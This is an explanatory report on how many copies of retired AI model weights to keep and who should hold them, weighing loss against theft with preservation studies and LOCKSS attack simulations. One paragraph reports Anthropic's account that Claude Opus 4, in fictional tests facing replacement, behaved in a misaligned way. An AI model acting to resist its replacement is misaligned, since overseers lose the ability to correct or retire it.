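# How many copies of archived AI model weights to keep, and who should hold them

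## What a weight archive must protect, and why copies both help and hurt

A weight archive is a long-term store for the files of trained AI models, chiefly models that their developer no longer offers to users. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace them every few months, so the number of old models grows quickly. Somebody has to decide whether to keep them, how many copies to keep, and who should hold them. Librarians who preserve digital journals want many institutions to each keep a copy and check it against the others. Security specialists who protect AI models from theft want the files in as few places as possible, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. The two groups mostly have different files in mind, but an archive of unreleased models needs protection from both loss and theft.

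### The file, and what it takes to run it

A language model consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The finished numbers are the model's *weights*, also called its numerical parameters (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). To run the model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and turns the result back into text. This requires the weights, a description of the order of operations (the architecture), a table for converting text into numbers and back (the tokenizer), and enough specialised chips. The description and the table are tiny compared with the weights, much of the software is public, and anyone with money can rent chips. So whoever holds the weights has almost everything they need to use the model.

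Models with public weights show that someone who has the weights needs little else to run a model. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a free download. According to Fortune (2026), it rivalled the best American models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without Moonshot's knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and users send text to a server and get text back. The company can then refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account, but it has no such control over someone who has a copy of the weights.

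Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes, but they are easy to estimate. A common format stores each parameter as a two-byte number, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A developer may round the numbers to one byte or less for everyday service, but nobody can undo the rounding, so an archive needs the unrounded original. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also assumes a "multi-terabyte" package. It puts the cost of keeping one at a few hundred dollars a year on ordinary cloud storage, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy, which would be well under 0.1% of the cost of training. These are one writer's round figures, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the cost of disk space would be a poor reason to keep one copy instead of three.

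### Who has promised to keep weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, contains the fullest public promise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost first step. Two months later, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its models to have, repeated the promise with slight changes. It allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete, and says Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, but it names no successor or mechanism.

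Anthropic calls a model *retired* when it no longer answers requests. Its developer documentation page *Model deprecations* lists nineteen retired versions as of November 2026, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Opus 4.1, and gives 30 November as the retirement date of a twentieth, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even at two terabytes each, the weights of all twenty would fit on a few drives.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, including an interview about its development and use. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model stayed available to paying subscribers of the chat site and, on request, to developers. Anthropic made no such offer for later models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Serving a model costs more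 than storing it mostly because of the chips. To serve a model, a provider must either keep a copy loaded or start one up for each request, which is slow and expensive, whereas a stored model needs only a drive.

Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears, and researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and had no other recourse, it engaged in what Anthropic calls misaligned behaviour, and the company hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

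The programmer Simon Willison dismissed two of the four as science fiction but still favoured archiving all weights. The blogger thezvi, who discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thinks Willison is wrong about those two. Their disagreement hardly affects the case for an archive, because research and users' attachment are reason enough to spend a few hundred dollars a year.

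thezvi also judged in November 2025 that Anthropic had gone beyond anything visible at other AI labs. The nearest thing from OpenAI is a remark about a single model. On 1 May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights of GPT-4 "on a special hard drive" for future historians, as quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. Altman gave no duration. The company's schedule for developers, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, promises at least six months' notice before a generally available model shuts down, and defines a shut-down model as one that is no longer accessible. That definition leaves open whether the file survives.

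OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and a group of devoted users was still campaigning for the model in the autumn. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a proposal that one of them published on 7 October. The campaigner wanted OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. The request suggests that OpenAI had published no archive policy by then.

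In its commitment, Anthropic specified what it will keep and for how long. It did not say how many copies there are, where they are stored, or whether anyone outside the company holds one.

### Terms for what can go wrong

Here, *loss* means that nobody entitled to the original weights can recover them any more, and *theft* means that somebody not entitled to them obtains enough to reconstruct them. Security engineers usually describe these dangers in terms of three properties of stored data: *confidentiality* (only authorised people can read it), *integrity* (it is unchanged) and *availability* (authorised people can get it when they need it). Theft is a failure of confidentiality. Loss is a permanent failure of availability, and it can begin as a failure of integrity if damage spreads to every copy before anyone notices.

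A *replica* is a complete copy of the archived data. A *custodian* is an organisation or site that holds a replica, part of the data, or a key. Custodians detect damage with a *hash*, a short number that a standard procedure computes from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a different one. An *audit* checks that the data is still present and unchanged, usually by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the recorded value. Hashing a two-terabyte file on a drive that reads 200 megabytes a second takes a little under three hours. *Repair* means replacing damaged data from a copy, or from pieces, known to be good, so an archive with only one replica can detect damage but cannot repair it.

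Encryption scrambles data with a *key*, a secret number typically only 32 bytes long. As long as the cipher is secure, nobody can read the scrambled data, called *ciphertext*, without the key. A hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about them, so an archive can publish it and let anybody keep a copy.

Audits also matter to outsiders. *Proof of retention* points out that a company could quietly delete a retired model and no one would know. It proposes that developers register a fingerprint (a hash) of each file when they archive it, then periodically publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold the matching file. Each proof has to draw on pieces of the file that the company could not predict in advance, because otherwise the company could delete the file and repost the old hash. Someone independent must also confirm at the outset that the registered file is the real model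 and not, in the post's example, a long string of zeros.

The post calls this scheme strictly safer than depositing the weights with a third party, because it creates no new copies. That is true for theft, but the scheme does not protect against loss. If the only building that holds the file burns down, the model is gone, and the scheme only helps the public find out quickly, because the proofs stop.

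### What one more replica does

Each further replica gives an archive another source for repair, and gives a thief another place to steal from. The two effects don't cancel out, because loss and theft add up in different ways. Loss requires every replica to fail before anyone repairs it. Theft requires a thief to reach just one. Suppose that over some long period, with no repairs, each of *n* replicas has a chance *p* of failing and a chance *q* of falling to a thief, all independently of one another. Then

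chance of loss = *p*ⁿ

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *q* when *q* is small.

With invented figures of 10% for *p* and 1% for *q*, the numbers run as follows.

| Replicas | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.94% |

The second replica lowers the chance of loss by nine percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about one. The fourth lowers the chance of loss by less than a tenth of a point and again raises the chance of theft by about one. If both outcomes are equally bad, two replicas give the lowest total harm, and three are almost as good. If loss is ten times as bad as theft, the best number is three, and if theft is ten times as bad as loss, it is one. The inputs are made up, so these results are not recommendations, but they show that the right number of replicas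 depends on how one weighs the two harms, which may change as a model ages.

Real replicas are seldom independent, either. In a *correlated failure*, one cause destroys, corrupts or exposes several copies at once. It might be a faulty program that runs at every site, or a single administrator's password that opens them all. It might also be the end of the company that owns them. Anthropic's firm promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and if one company owns all ten replicas, its end threatens all ten. thezvi suggested a commitment that others would take over the weights in that event, until it is safe to release them. An outside custodian removes the dependence on one company, but adds a second organisation whose staff, buildings and networks a thief could target.

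Library practice developed around files where *q* hardly matters. Thousands of readers already have a published journal article, and a leaked copy costs the publisher a sale at most. An extra custodian therefore has almost no downside in LOCKSS (short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system in which libraries hold replicas and audit one another. But the first leak of unreleased weights is permanent, because the thief can copy the file without limit. The developer loses its trade secrets and every control it had over how people use the model. This is why security guidance, such as the graded levels that RAND, an American research institute, drew up for model weights, favors few copies.

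Publishing the weights would remove the conflict between preserving them and keeping them secret. Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 becomes a custodian of it, even unintentionally, and there is no secret left to steal. The GPT-4o campaigner in effect asked for this, and several people asked the same of Anthropic in 2025. thezvi thought the demand unreasonable because of the trade secrets involved, and doubted that release would even be good for the models. As long as developers agree that the demand is unreasonable, their archives have to both preserve the weights and keep them secret.

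Archives have one advantage over the servers that run current models: they don't have to serve anybody. A model in service has to sit on networked machines and answer within seconds. An archive can keep its replicas on drives or tapes with no network connection, in a vault that takes two people to open, and take a week to produce a file. Few people who want to revive a model from 2024 will mind waiting a week. A remote attacker can't reach a disconnected drive, though an insider can. But somebody must fetch the drive and plug it in for every audit, so audits will be rarer and damage may go unnoticed for longer.

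The vault also doesn't protect copies outside it. Claude Opus 3 still runs for subscribers, and Anthropic notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model can remain in service there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. As long as any server still runs a model, it is easier to steal from there than from the archive.

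## Probability models and simulations of accidental loss

The formulas for loss, *p*ⁿ, and theft, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, need a time span before anyone can apply them to an archive. Take a decade, with the same invented figures as before (*p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01). Now add a 1% chance per decade of a single event that destroys every replica. It could be a court order to delete the model, or an administrator with access to every site who runs the wrong command. If *c* is the chance of that event, then

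chance of loss = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of replicas grows, but the first stays where it is.

| Replicas | Loss, independent failures only | Loss, with the common event | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.049 |

The archive's chance of loss cannot fall below 1%, however many copies it keeps, because there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys them all. Going from three copies to five lowers the chance of loss by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by almost two points. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower the chance of loss five times as much, without raising the chance of theft.

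A common cause of failure makes it more likely that every copy is lost, but less likely that a thief gets at least one. Suppose one administrator's password is the only way into five vaults, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting it. The chance of theft is then 1%. If each vault instead has its own equally careful administrator, and the thief has an independent 1% chance of getting each password, the chance of getting into at least one vault is 4.9%. Having five administrators still makes the copies much safer against a wrong command.

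### Replicas that fail together

If failed replicas are replaced, each failure adds risk only until the replacement is made. Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled this in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* for data on two disks, where the data is lost if the second disk fails before the first is repaired. They separated visible faults, which are noticed at once, from latent ones, such as a decayed patch of disk that goes unnoticed until someone tries to read it. They used one manufacturer's figures for its drives and an estimate that latent faults are five times as common as visible ones. The chance of losing the data within fifty years was 79% if nobody looked for latent faults, and 0.8% if the disks were checked three times a year. With the same checks, the chance rose to 7.8% when they assumed that one fault makes the next arrive ten times as fast.

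For *r* replicas, if somebody notices every fault immediately, they estimated

mean time to loss = *M* × (*α* × *M* / *R*)ʳ⁻¹

where *M* is the mean time between faults in one replica, *R* is the time a repair takes, and *α* measures independence. It equals 1 when faults are independent and gets smaller as they become more correlated. Each further replica multiplies the expected life of the data by *αM*/*R*. With their drive (1.4 million hours between faults, twenty minutes to repair) that factor is 4.2 million if faults are independent. At the lowest value of *α* they thought reasonable, it is ten. Nobody knows where between those two a real archive lies, and Baker and colleagues admitted that a single multiplier vastly simplifies how faults are connected.

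Google has measured correlated failures in its own storage. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues followed tens of Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines, for a year. About 37% of machine failures came in bursts, meaning another machine failed within two minutes. They fed the observed failures into a model, then ran it again with the same number of failures but no correlation between them. The table shows the model's results as the mean time before a given piece of data becomes unavailable, converted from days to years.

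| Replicas in one cluster | With the observed bursts | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years |

If replicas fail independently, each extra one multiplies the expected time to data loss by two or three thousand. When failures come in bursts, the third replica multiplies it by 46 and the fifth by only 17. Location matters more than adding a replica. Four replicas split between two clusters, with a day allowed for copying data across, last about 77 times as long as four in the same cluster. This somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting them, because the model assumes that separate data centres fail independently.

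Most of these outages were temporary, so they are a poor model for a custodian going bankrupt. Still, Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, found a similar pattern in outage records from three other groups of machines scattered across the internet. The largest 1% of failures caused most of the loss of availability, and past failures were almost useless for predicting them. For systems that need a majority of replicas to agree, even doubling or tripling the number of replicas helped little beyond a certain point.

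### Simulated archives

In *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies* (2024), MIT researchers Micah Altman and Richard Landau simulated whole archives instead of solving equations. They ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of a library that keeps copies of 10,000 documents on servers belonging to separate institutions, and first circulated their results in 2019.

The simulation includes failures at four levels. At the lowest level, small areas of disk go bad, and one bad area ruins that copy of a document. At the second, a "glitch" such as broken air conditioning speeds up the decay for a while. At the third, a server fails and an entire copy of the collection is lost because a company folds, merges or makes a billing mistake. At the highest, "shocks" such as recessions, wars and censorship either shorten the lives of many servers or destroy several at once. The library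 discovers most of these failures only when it checks its copies.

Regular audits mattered more than additional copies. Against disk decay, three copies audited yearly outlasted five unaudited copies, and without audits no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over a long period. Five copies audited yearly lasted more than a century across the range of disk quality that Altman and Landau considered realistic. Glitches had the same effect as slightly worse disks, so they didn't change this result.

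An audit also has to reach every document. If a library checks a random tenth of its holdings each month, any given document has a 28% chance of going unchecked for a year. Altman and Landau therefore recommend checking the collection in order, about 2% a week, though in their small test of the two methods the difference was obvious only at high error rates.

Model weights are much bigger than the simulated documents, which affects how an archive should audit them. Altman and Landau put the plausible half-life of a megabyte of disk at between 100 million and a billion hours. At those rates, each replica of a two-terabyte file would pick up an error every three to thirty days. An archive that hashed only the whole file would find every replica damaged at every yearly audit. It should instead hash the file in small blocks and repair each damaged block from an intact copy, which makes disk decay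 manageable. With one-megabyte blocks, three replicas and a yearly audit, the chance that some block goes bad in all three replicas within the same year is about one in two million, even at the worse rate.

The custodians are harder to rely on. Five copies with yearly audits survived for decades only if half the servers lasted at least eight to ten years, and studies of company lifespans suggest that half of all firms disappear within a decade, probably sooner in technology. More frequent checks help a great deal, as a graph of yearly and quarterly audits shows in Altman and Landau (2019), the earlier version of *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*. By simple arithmetic, if half of custodians fail within ten years, each has a 6.7% chance of failing in a given year, and all five would fail between two yearly checks about once in 740,000 years. With quarterly checks and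 prompt replacement of failed custodians, this would happen about once in 170 million years.

Shocks called for more frequent checks and possibly more copies. When a shock could kill two servers at once, five or even seven copies with quarterly checks gave too little protection, but weekly checks, perhaps with slightly more copies, gave enough. When it could kill three, even nine copies with monthly checks could not reliably save the collection, though eight with weekly checks might. Altman and Landau settled on five copies with weekly checks for all but the worst circumstances, and seven or eight for very severe upheavals.

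A weekly check of the simulated library takes little work. Each server holds either all of its documents or none, so reading a few is enough. If the weights are on a disconnected drive in a vault, a weekly phone call can confirm that the custodian still exists, but not that the drive still works.

Replacing a custodian of secret weights would also take longer than replacing a library's copy of its journals, which the library can copy to a new server in days without a security clearance. David Rosenthal, a founder of LOCKSS, gives a formula for the effect of such delays in *How few copies?* on DSHR's Blog (2016), a commentary on Landau's early simulations. The share of time a replica is missing equals the time to detect a failure plus the time to repair it, divided by the average time between failures. If a custodian fails every ten years, the archive takes six months to notice, and vetting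 a trustworthy replacement takes another six, that custodian's replica is missing a tenth of the time.

### Three, four or seven

Despite results like these, most archivists quote three as the number of copies to keep. The best-known guidance comes from the National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), an American group of preservation organisations. In a draft posted by the Library of Congress (2012), the first level of protection required two complete copies and the second required at least three. NDSA revised the guidance in 2019 and March 2026, according to its *Levels of Digital Preservation*. The higher levels of the current version still require three copies, and add requirements for different disaster risks and types of storage, according to APTrust's *Copy backup version replica what are we actually counting* (2026).

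APTrust, a consortium that preserves digital collections, also warns against counting copies that aren't independent. A cloud provider may automatically keep data in several regions, which protects it against an earthquake. But all of those copies depend on one company and can be lost along with a single account, so they do little to protect against a mistake by the provider.

In *Where Did The Number 3 Come From?* on DSHR's Blog (2022), Rosenthal concluded that the choice of three copies has no strong theoretical justification. One reader defended the number more modestly, pointing out that an archive with three copies still has a backup while it replaces a lost one, whereas an archive with two is down to its last copy. Another, who had helped choose three as a benchmark for preserved journals, said it was meant as a simple indicator, not a guarantee.

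In 1982 computer scientists proved how many participants a system needs to tolerate *Byzantine faults*, a related problem in which a faulty participant may do anything, including lie. Suppose *n* custodians vote on which version of a file is correct, and up to *f* of them may be faulty. Because *f* custodians may never answer, the vote has to work with *n* − *f* answers. But the silent custodians may be honest and merely slow, in which case all *f* liars could be among those who answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest answers, which outnumber the lies only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. So four custodians can tolerate one liar, and seven can tolerate two.

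Altman and Landau apply the same rule to the servers that carry out audits. If an attacker controls two of them, the archive needs seven. If a shock can also remove three honest servers, only four of the seven would remain, two of them corrupt, so the archive must start with ten.

The proof offers no guarantee if more than *f* custodians fail, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is. Rosenthal also notes that seven replicas cost 2.33 times as much as three. On a fixed budget, each of seven would get less than half the money that each of three would, and would fail more often. Rosenthal thinks three truly independent services, each with several copies, are probably safe against anything short of economic collapse or a huge solar storm.

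Rosenthal (2017), in *Risks of encryption & compression built into storage options?*, calls three replicas the absolute minimum without attacks and four the minimum with them. *Archive vs. Ransomware* on DSHR's Blog (2017) gives the reasoning. With two independent copies, malicious software has to reach both almost simultaneously to destroy the data. With a third copy, a vote can settle which of two conflicting versions is right, and a fourth keeps the vote working when one custodian is unreachable. Experience with LOCKSS, whose libraries vote on hashes of their copies, suggested keeping seven or more, because small archives are slow to detect problems.

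A weight archive can get most of this protection without seven replicas. Replicas have to vote because an attacker who alters a file can also alter the hash stored beside it. If the archive instead publishes the hash in a hundred places, anyone can recognise a correct replica, and one correct replica is enough for recovery. The Byzantine rule then applies to the people keeping the hash, who hold nothing worth stealing. Only *f* + 1 custodians of the weights are needed to survive *f* failures.

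### Failures nobody can measure

Rosenthal's advice is less exact than these numbers. In *How Few Copies?* on DSHR's Blog (2011), an earlier talk to audiovisual archivists, Rosenthal gave four rules of thumb. Data is safer with more copies, less correlation between them, more reliable individual copies, and faster detection and repair. All four have diminishing returns, and Rosenthal ranked them in that order for normal cases.

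The ranking is hard to reconcile with the work of Baker, Rosenthal and colleagues, who found that extra replicas add little unless they are independent, and who put fast detection of faults among the most important measures. But Rosenthal made an exception for film archives, which can't afford many copies of such large files. He said they should first spread the few they have across different technologies and administrators, then make each one more reliable. Weight archives are also limited to a few copies, but by the risk of theft rather than the price of disks.

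Rosenthal gave rules of thumb because the data for anything better doesn't exist. His 2011 talk uses the example of an archive designed to have a 50% chance of keeping every bit of a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) intact for a century. Each bit would need a half-life about 60 million times the age of the universe. For a two-terabyte model, the figure is still more than 100,000 times the age of the universe, and both are far too long to measure. Storage companies simulate their systems instead, but Rosenthal considers the results useless. The simulations include disk failures but leave out operator error, insider attacks and bankruptcy, which people who run large data centres name as the most important causes of loss. The companies also want good results, and face no penalty if the results turn out to be wrong.

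Correlated failures are even harder to measure than ordinary ones, because an archive would need records of many rare disasters that each struck several copies at once. Victims often conceal the worst cases out of embarrassment, as Rosenthal wrote on DSHR's Blog (2010). All these gaps bias recommendations towards too few copies. The shortage of data also affects Rosenthal's minimum of about seven copies for LOCKSS, which comes from experience. He complains that people keep quoting it as a hard number for every kind of system.

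The 2016 commentary applied this criticism directly to Landau, arguing that a correlated failure can remove any number of copies, perhaps all of them, and that nobody has the data to say how often that happens. Altman and Landau partly addressed this by including shocks in their later simulations, which show how much protection a given number of copies offers if disasters of a certain size arrive at a certain rate. Anyone can rerun their published code with other assumptions. They also tell users to add a shock wherever two custodians share a hidden dependency, such as the same cloud provider.

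They could not supply the rates, however, and their largest shock destroys three servers. An archive with five intact copies always has two left after one such shock, so its operators can restore the others if they notice the loss in time. The simulations include nothing like the common event described at the start of this section, which destroys every copy at once, however many there are. Such an event is plausible for a company's weight archive, because the same owner, lawyers and often the same few engineers control every replica. The finding that checks and independence matter as much as the number of copies is convincing, since the failures measured at Google support it. The specific figures of five, seven and eight depend on assumptions that nobody has tested for AI companies.

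### Theft is missing from the models

Neither group of modellers treated the risk of theft as a drawback of keeping more copies. Baker and colleagues list theft among the threats to an archive, but their equation has no term for it. In Altman and Landau's model, a curator minimises loss within a budget, so money is the only reason not to add another copy. Leaving theft out is reasonable for journals. For model weights, these results can suggest how many copies guard against a given kind of loss, but not whether that protection justifies the added risk of theft.

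Rosenthal values large numbers of copies partly because they make a document very difficult to suppress. The 2010 post gives the example of the network of American libraries that held government documents on paper. To recall a volume, the government had to notify many librarians, some of whom would publicize the request or hide a copy. An AI developer that wants to keep its weights secret would consider such a librarian an insider threat.

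The difference grows over time. Audits and repairs can restore an archive to its full set of replicas after each failure, so the risk of loss need not build up, but nobody can undo a theft, so the risk of theft accumulates. At the invented rate of 1% per replica per decade, the chance that at least one replica is stolen over a century is 10% with one replica, 26% with three, 39% with five, and 55% with eight.

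Even those figures depend on keeping the number of replicas fixed, so the archive has to send the weights to a new custodian whenever one fails. With five replicas and custodians that have a ten-year half-life, it would do so about 35 times in a century. About 40 organisations would have held the weights by then. Most of them would have closed, merged or changed their business, and somebody would have to destroy the drive each one left behind.

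## Simulated attacks on many replicas that audit each other

Most of the failures in the models so far are accidents, but an attacker can choose which replicas to damage and can make the replicas they control answer audits falsely. The designers of LOCKSS, a system in which libraries keep replicas of journals and audit one another, expected such attacks because powerful people sometimes want a published article changed or suppressed. They simulated attackers with unlimited computing power who spend decades trying to replace a document with a false version.

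Rosenthal and Reich (2000) described the first prototype. Engineers usually build a system with the fewest replicas that can survive the expected faults, perhaps five, and keep them under tight central control. A successful journal archive would have far more, possibly hundreds, because every library wants its own copy of what it has paid for. Nobody can manage hundreds of independent libraries, so Rosenthal and Reich used the extra replicas to do without central control. Each library's computer polls a few others instead of holding an election among all the replicas.

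### One poll, step by step

Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) redesigned the poll in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* because the version on trial at about 50 libraries did not scale well. Each poll covers one unit of content, normally a year's run of a journal. For each unit, a library's computer, or *peer*, keeps two lists of other peers. The *reference list* contains peers it has dealt with recently, about 60 in the simulations. The *friends list*, which only the librarian changes, contains peers whose operators the librarian knows personally or professionally. About every three months, at a random time, the peer calls a poll on its own copy.

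1. The caller picks 20 peers at random from its reference list. These form the *inner circle*. It sends each one an invitation, and the two agree on a temporary key to encrypt the rest of their exchange.
2. Each invited peer accepts or declines, and sends back a fresh random number, the *challenge*.
3. For each peer that accepts, the caller carries out a long and otherwise useless computation and sends the result as a *proof of effort*. The computation depends on the challenge, so nobody can do it in advance.
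4. Each voter checks the proof and nominates ten peers from its own reference list. The caller picks some of the nominees at random, the same number from each voter, and invites them too. They form the *outer circle*.
5. Each voter hashes its copy of the journal together with the challenge and further proofs of effort, and sends the results as its vote. A voter that has deleted the journal and kept only an old hash cannot produce them.
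6. The caller repeats the hashes on its own copy and counts how many inner-circle votes match. Outer-circle votes don't count towards the result. They only show that the newcomers hold the journal and will do the work.

The caller needs at least 10 valid votes, and a landslide may include at most 3 dissenters. For example, if 16 of the 20 invited peers return valid votes, 13 or more matches confirm the caller's copy, 3 or fewer mean it is damaged, and anything in between raises an alarm.

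| Valid votes | Match the caller's copy | Differ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 1 | Landslide win: the caller waits about three months for its next poll |
| 16 | 2 | 14 | Landslide loss: the caller repairs its copy |
| 16 | 9 | 7 | No landslide: the caller alerts a human |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Too few votes: the caller starts another poll at once |

After the landslide loss in the second row, the caller picks one of the 14 dissenters at random and asks for its copy. It checks that the new copy matches the dissenter's vote, then recounts all the votes. Fourteen now match the new copy and two differ, so the poll ends in a landslide win. After an alarm, the librarians have to compare their copies, work out which version is genuine, and find any compromised machines.

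The proofs of effort mean that taking part under a false identity requires a lot of computing. In the simulations, hashing the journal once takes two minutes. The caller spends about 17 minutes of computing on each voter, and the voter spends about 13 in return. A poll of 20 voters therefore takes the caller nearly six hours of computing. An archive can work this slowly because its purpose is to prevent change.

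### Why tampering produces close votes

Random damage differs from one replica to the next. If a disk error damages one library's copy, that library loses its next poll by a landslide, while the others still win theirs, perhaps with one dissenting vote. A forger, by contrast, needs many replicas to contain the same false text. To go from nearly all genuine to nearly all false, the network must pass through a period in which both versions are common. If half the peers hold the false version and every peer votes according to the version it holds, about 98% of polls with 16 votes end without a landslide and raise an alarm.

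Maniatis and colleagues therefore gave their simulated attacker a more careful strategy. The attacker's machines vote for the false version only when they can win by a landslide, which requires at least ten votes with no more than three from loyal peers. Otherwise they vote for the genuine version. After a landslide for the false version, the machine that called the vote treats its own copy as damaged, and one of the attacker's machines supplies the false copy as a repair.

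The attacker's chance of getting such an opportunity depends on their share of the caller's reference list. The table shows the approximate chance in each poll, assuming each voter is drawn independently and at random from the list.

| Attacker's share of the list | Chance with 10 votes | Chance with 16 votes |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2% | 0.01% |
| One half | 17% | 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 7% |

So the attacker first has to fill loyal peers' reference lists with accomplices. Loyal voters nominate peers from their own lists, while the attacker's voters nominate only one another. In the simulations, an attacker who began with 20% of all peers could raise their average share of loyal peers' lists to between 40% and 55%.

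Several rules slow this down. The attacker can't make a loyal peer call a poll, so each loyal peer provides only about four opportunities a year, however many computers the attacker owns. Nominees join a reference list only after casting a vote that doesn't count but takes as much work as one that does. After a successful poll, the caller removes ten of the voters who decided it, so an accomplice has to keep working to stay on the list. The caller also adds a few names from its friends list, which is called *churn*. At 10%, the highest setting tested, it adds up to six names to a list of 60. An attacker can't get onto a friends list by nomination, so friends are less likely than nominees to be accomplices.

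Peers that have accepted a false copy can also expose the attack. They are still loyal, so they vote for the false version in every poll, including polls the attacker can't win. A poll called by a peer with a genuine copy raises an alarm if more than three of these peers vote in it and there are also more than three votes for the genuine version.

### Twenty years of lurking

Each simulation began with 1,000 peers, just after the attacker had taken over between 1% and 40% of them, for instance through a flaw in shared software. The attacker behaved well for up to 20 simulated years while nominating accomplices, then attacked for up to 10. The attacker had unlimited computing power and knew every setting exactly. Maniatis and colleagues called the damage irrecoverable if more than half of all peers were either controlled by the attacker or loyal but holding false copies.

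With 10% churn, no attacker who started with 34% or less of the peers caused irrecoverable damage. When attackers started with 35% or more, at most 12% of attacks succeeded. An attacker with 340 peers had to plant a false copy at more than 160 others, each in a separate poll, before any poll raised an alarm. Attackers who started with 8% of the peers had to lurk for more than 16 years to fill 40% of the reference lists, and then falsified only another 0.8% of the replicas.

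Even when the attacker controlled 34% of peers, the years of lurking and attacking raised a reader's chance of getting a false copy at most 2.7 percentage points above its level just after the initial takeover. Most of the harm came from that takeover, which was a starting assumption of the simulations.

Churn made a large difference. When callers added friends at a rate of 4% instead of 10%, irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker started with about 23% of the peers. Even at the lower rate and with 40% of peers subverted, an alarm still went off in time in 37% of runs.

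False alarms were rare. The simulations without an attacker assumed that each peer suffers hidden damage once every five to ten years. At the highest of these rates, the 1,000 peers together raised one false alarm every 44 days on average, or one per library every 120 years. The real test network had far less damage, which affected only one peer's polls in more than 200 machine-years.

The simulations show that an attacker of this kind will probably be detected early enough. They end at the first alarm, so they don't cover recovery, which depends on librarians taking the alarm seriously and being able to reach one another. Maniatis and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not shown the attacker's strategy to be the best available, and that no peer in their model changes sides after the initial takeover.

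The 2003 model's most important assumption is that peers run several independently written programs, so that one flaw exposes only some of them. Rosenthal and Reich had already accepted the criticism that if every peer ran the same program, one bug could destroy every copy of a journal. An attacker with a flaw that works on every peer would start with control of 100% of them, whereas the simulations stop at 40%.

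### Attackers who only waste time

An attacker can also damage an archive by stopping its audits, since ordinary disk errors then accumulate until no good copy is left. In the 2003 design, about 60 hostile machines could prevent 1,000 loyal peers from completing polls. A loyal peer calling a poll needed at least ten voters who were all free at the same time, while the attacker could invite victims into pointless polls one at a time.

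In *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (2005), Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues changed the protocol so that a caller collects its votes one by one over the whole three months. Each peer also records which others have received more votes from it than they have given back. It randomly ignores 80% of invitations from these indebted peers and 90% of those from strangers. Once it lets one of these invitations through, it rejects all others from indebted peers and strangers for a day. Voters can introduce peers they consider loyal, so that honest newcomers are not shut out.

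The sender must also spend a fifth of a full poll's computing effort on each invitation. A peer in debt needs five attempts on average to get an invitation through, so by then an attacker has spent as much effort as a full poll requires, even if they abandon the poll immediately.

The simulations ran 100 loyal peers for two simulated years and measured the average share of replicas that were damaged. Without an attack, it was 0.05%. A flood of hostile invitations from an attacker with unlimited computing power raised it to about 0.06% and made the loyal peers do about two and a half times as much work for each successful poll. When the attacker instead blocked every peer's network connections for six months at a time, with a month's pause in between, the share rose to 0.35%.

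These results depend partly on the number of replicas. An attacker had to silence most of the network for months, because any peer that could still reach others went on checking and repairing its copy. Giuli and colleagues note that if a document depended on only a few replicas, an attacker could concentrate on cutting those off from each other. They say their goal was to make each replica cheap, not to minimise the number of replicas. Letting every subscribing library keep one also avoided long negotiations with publishers over a central archive.

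### Polling in use at CLOCKSS

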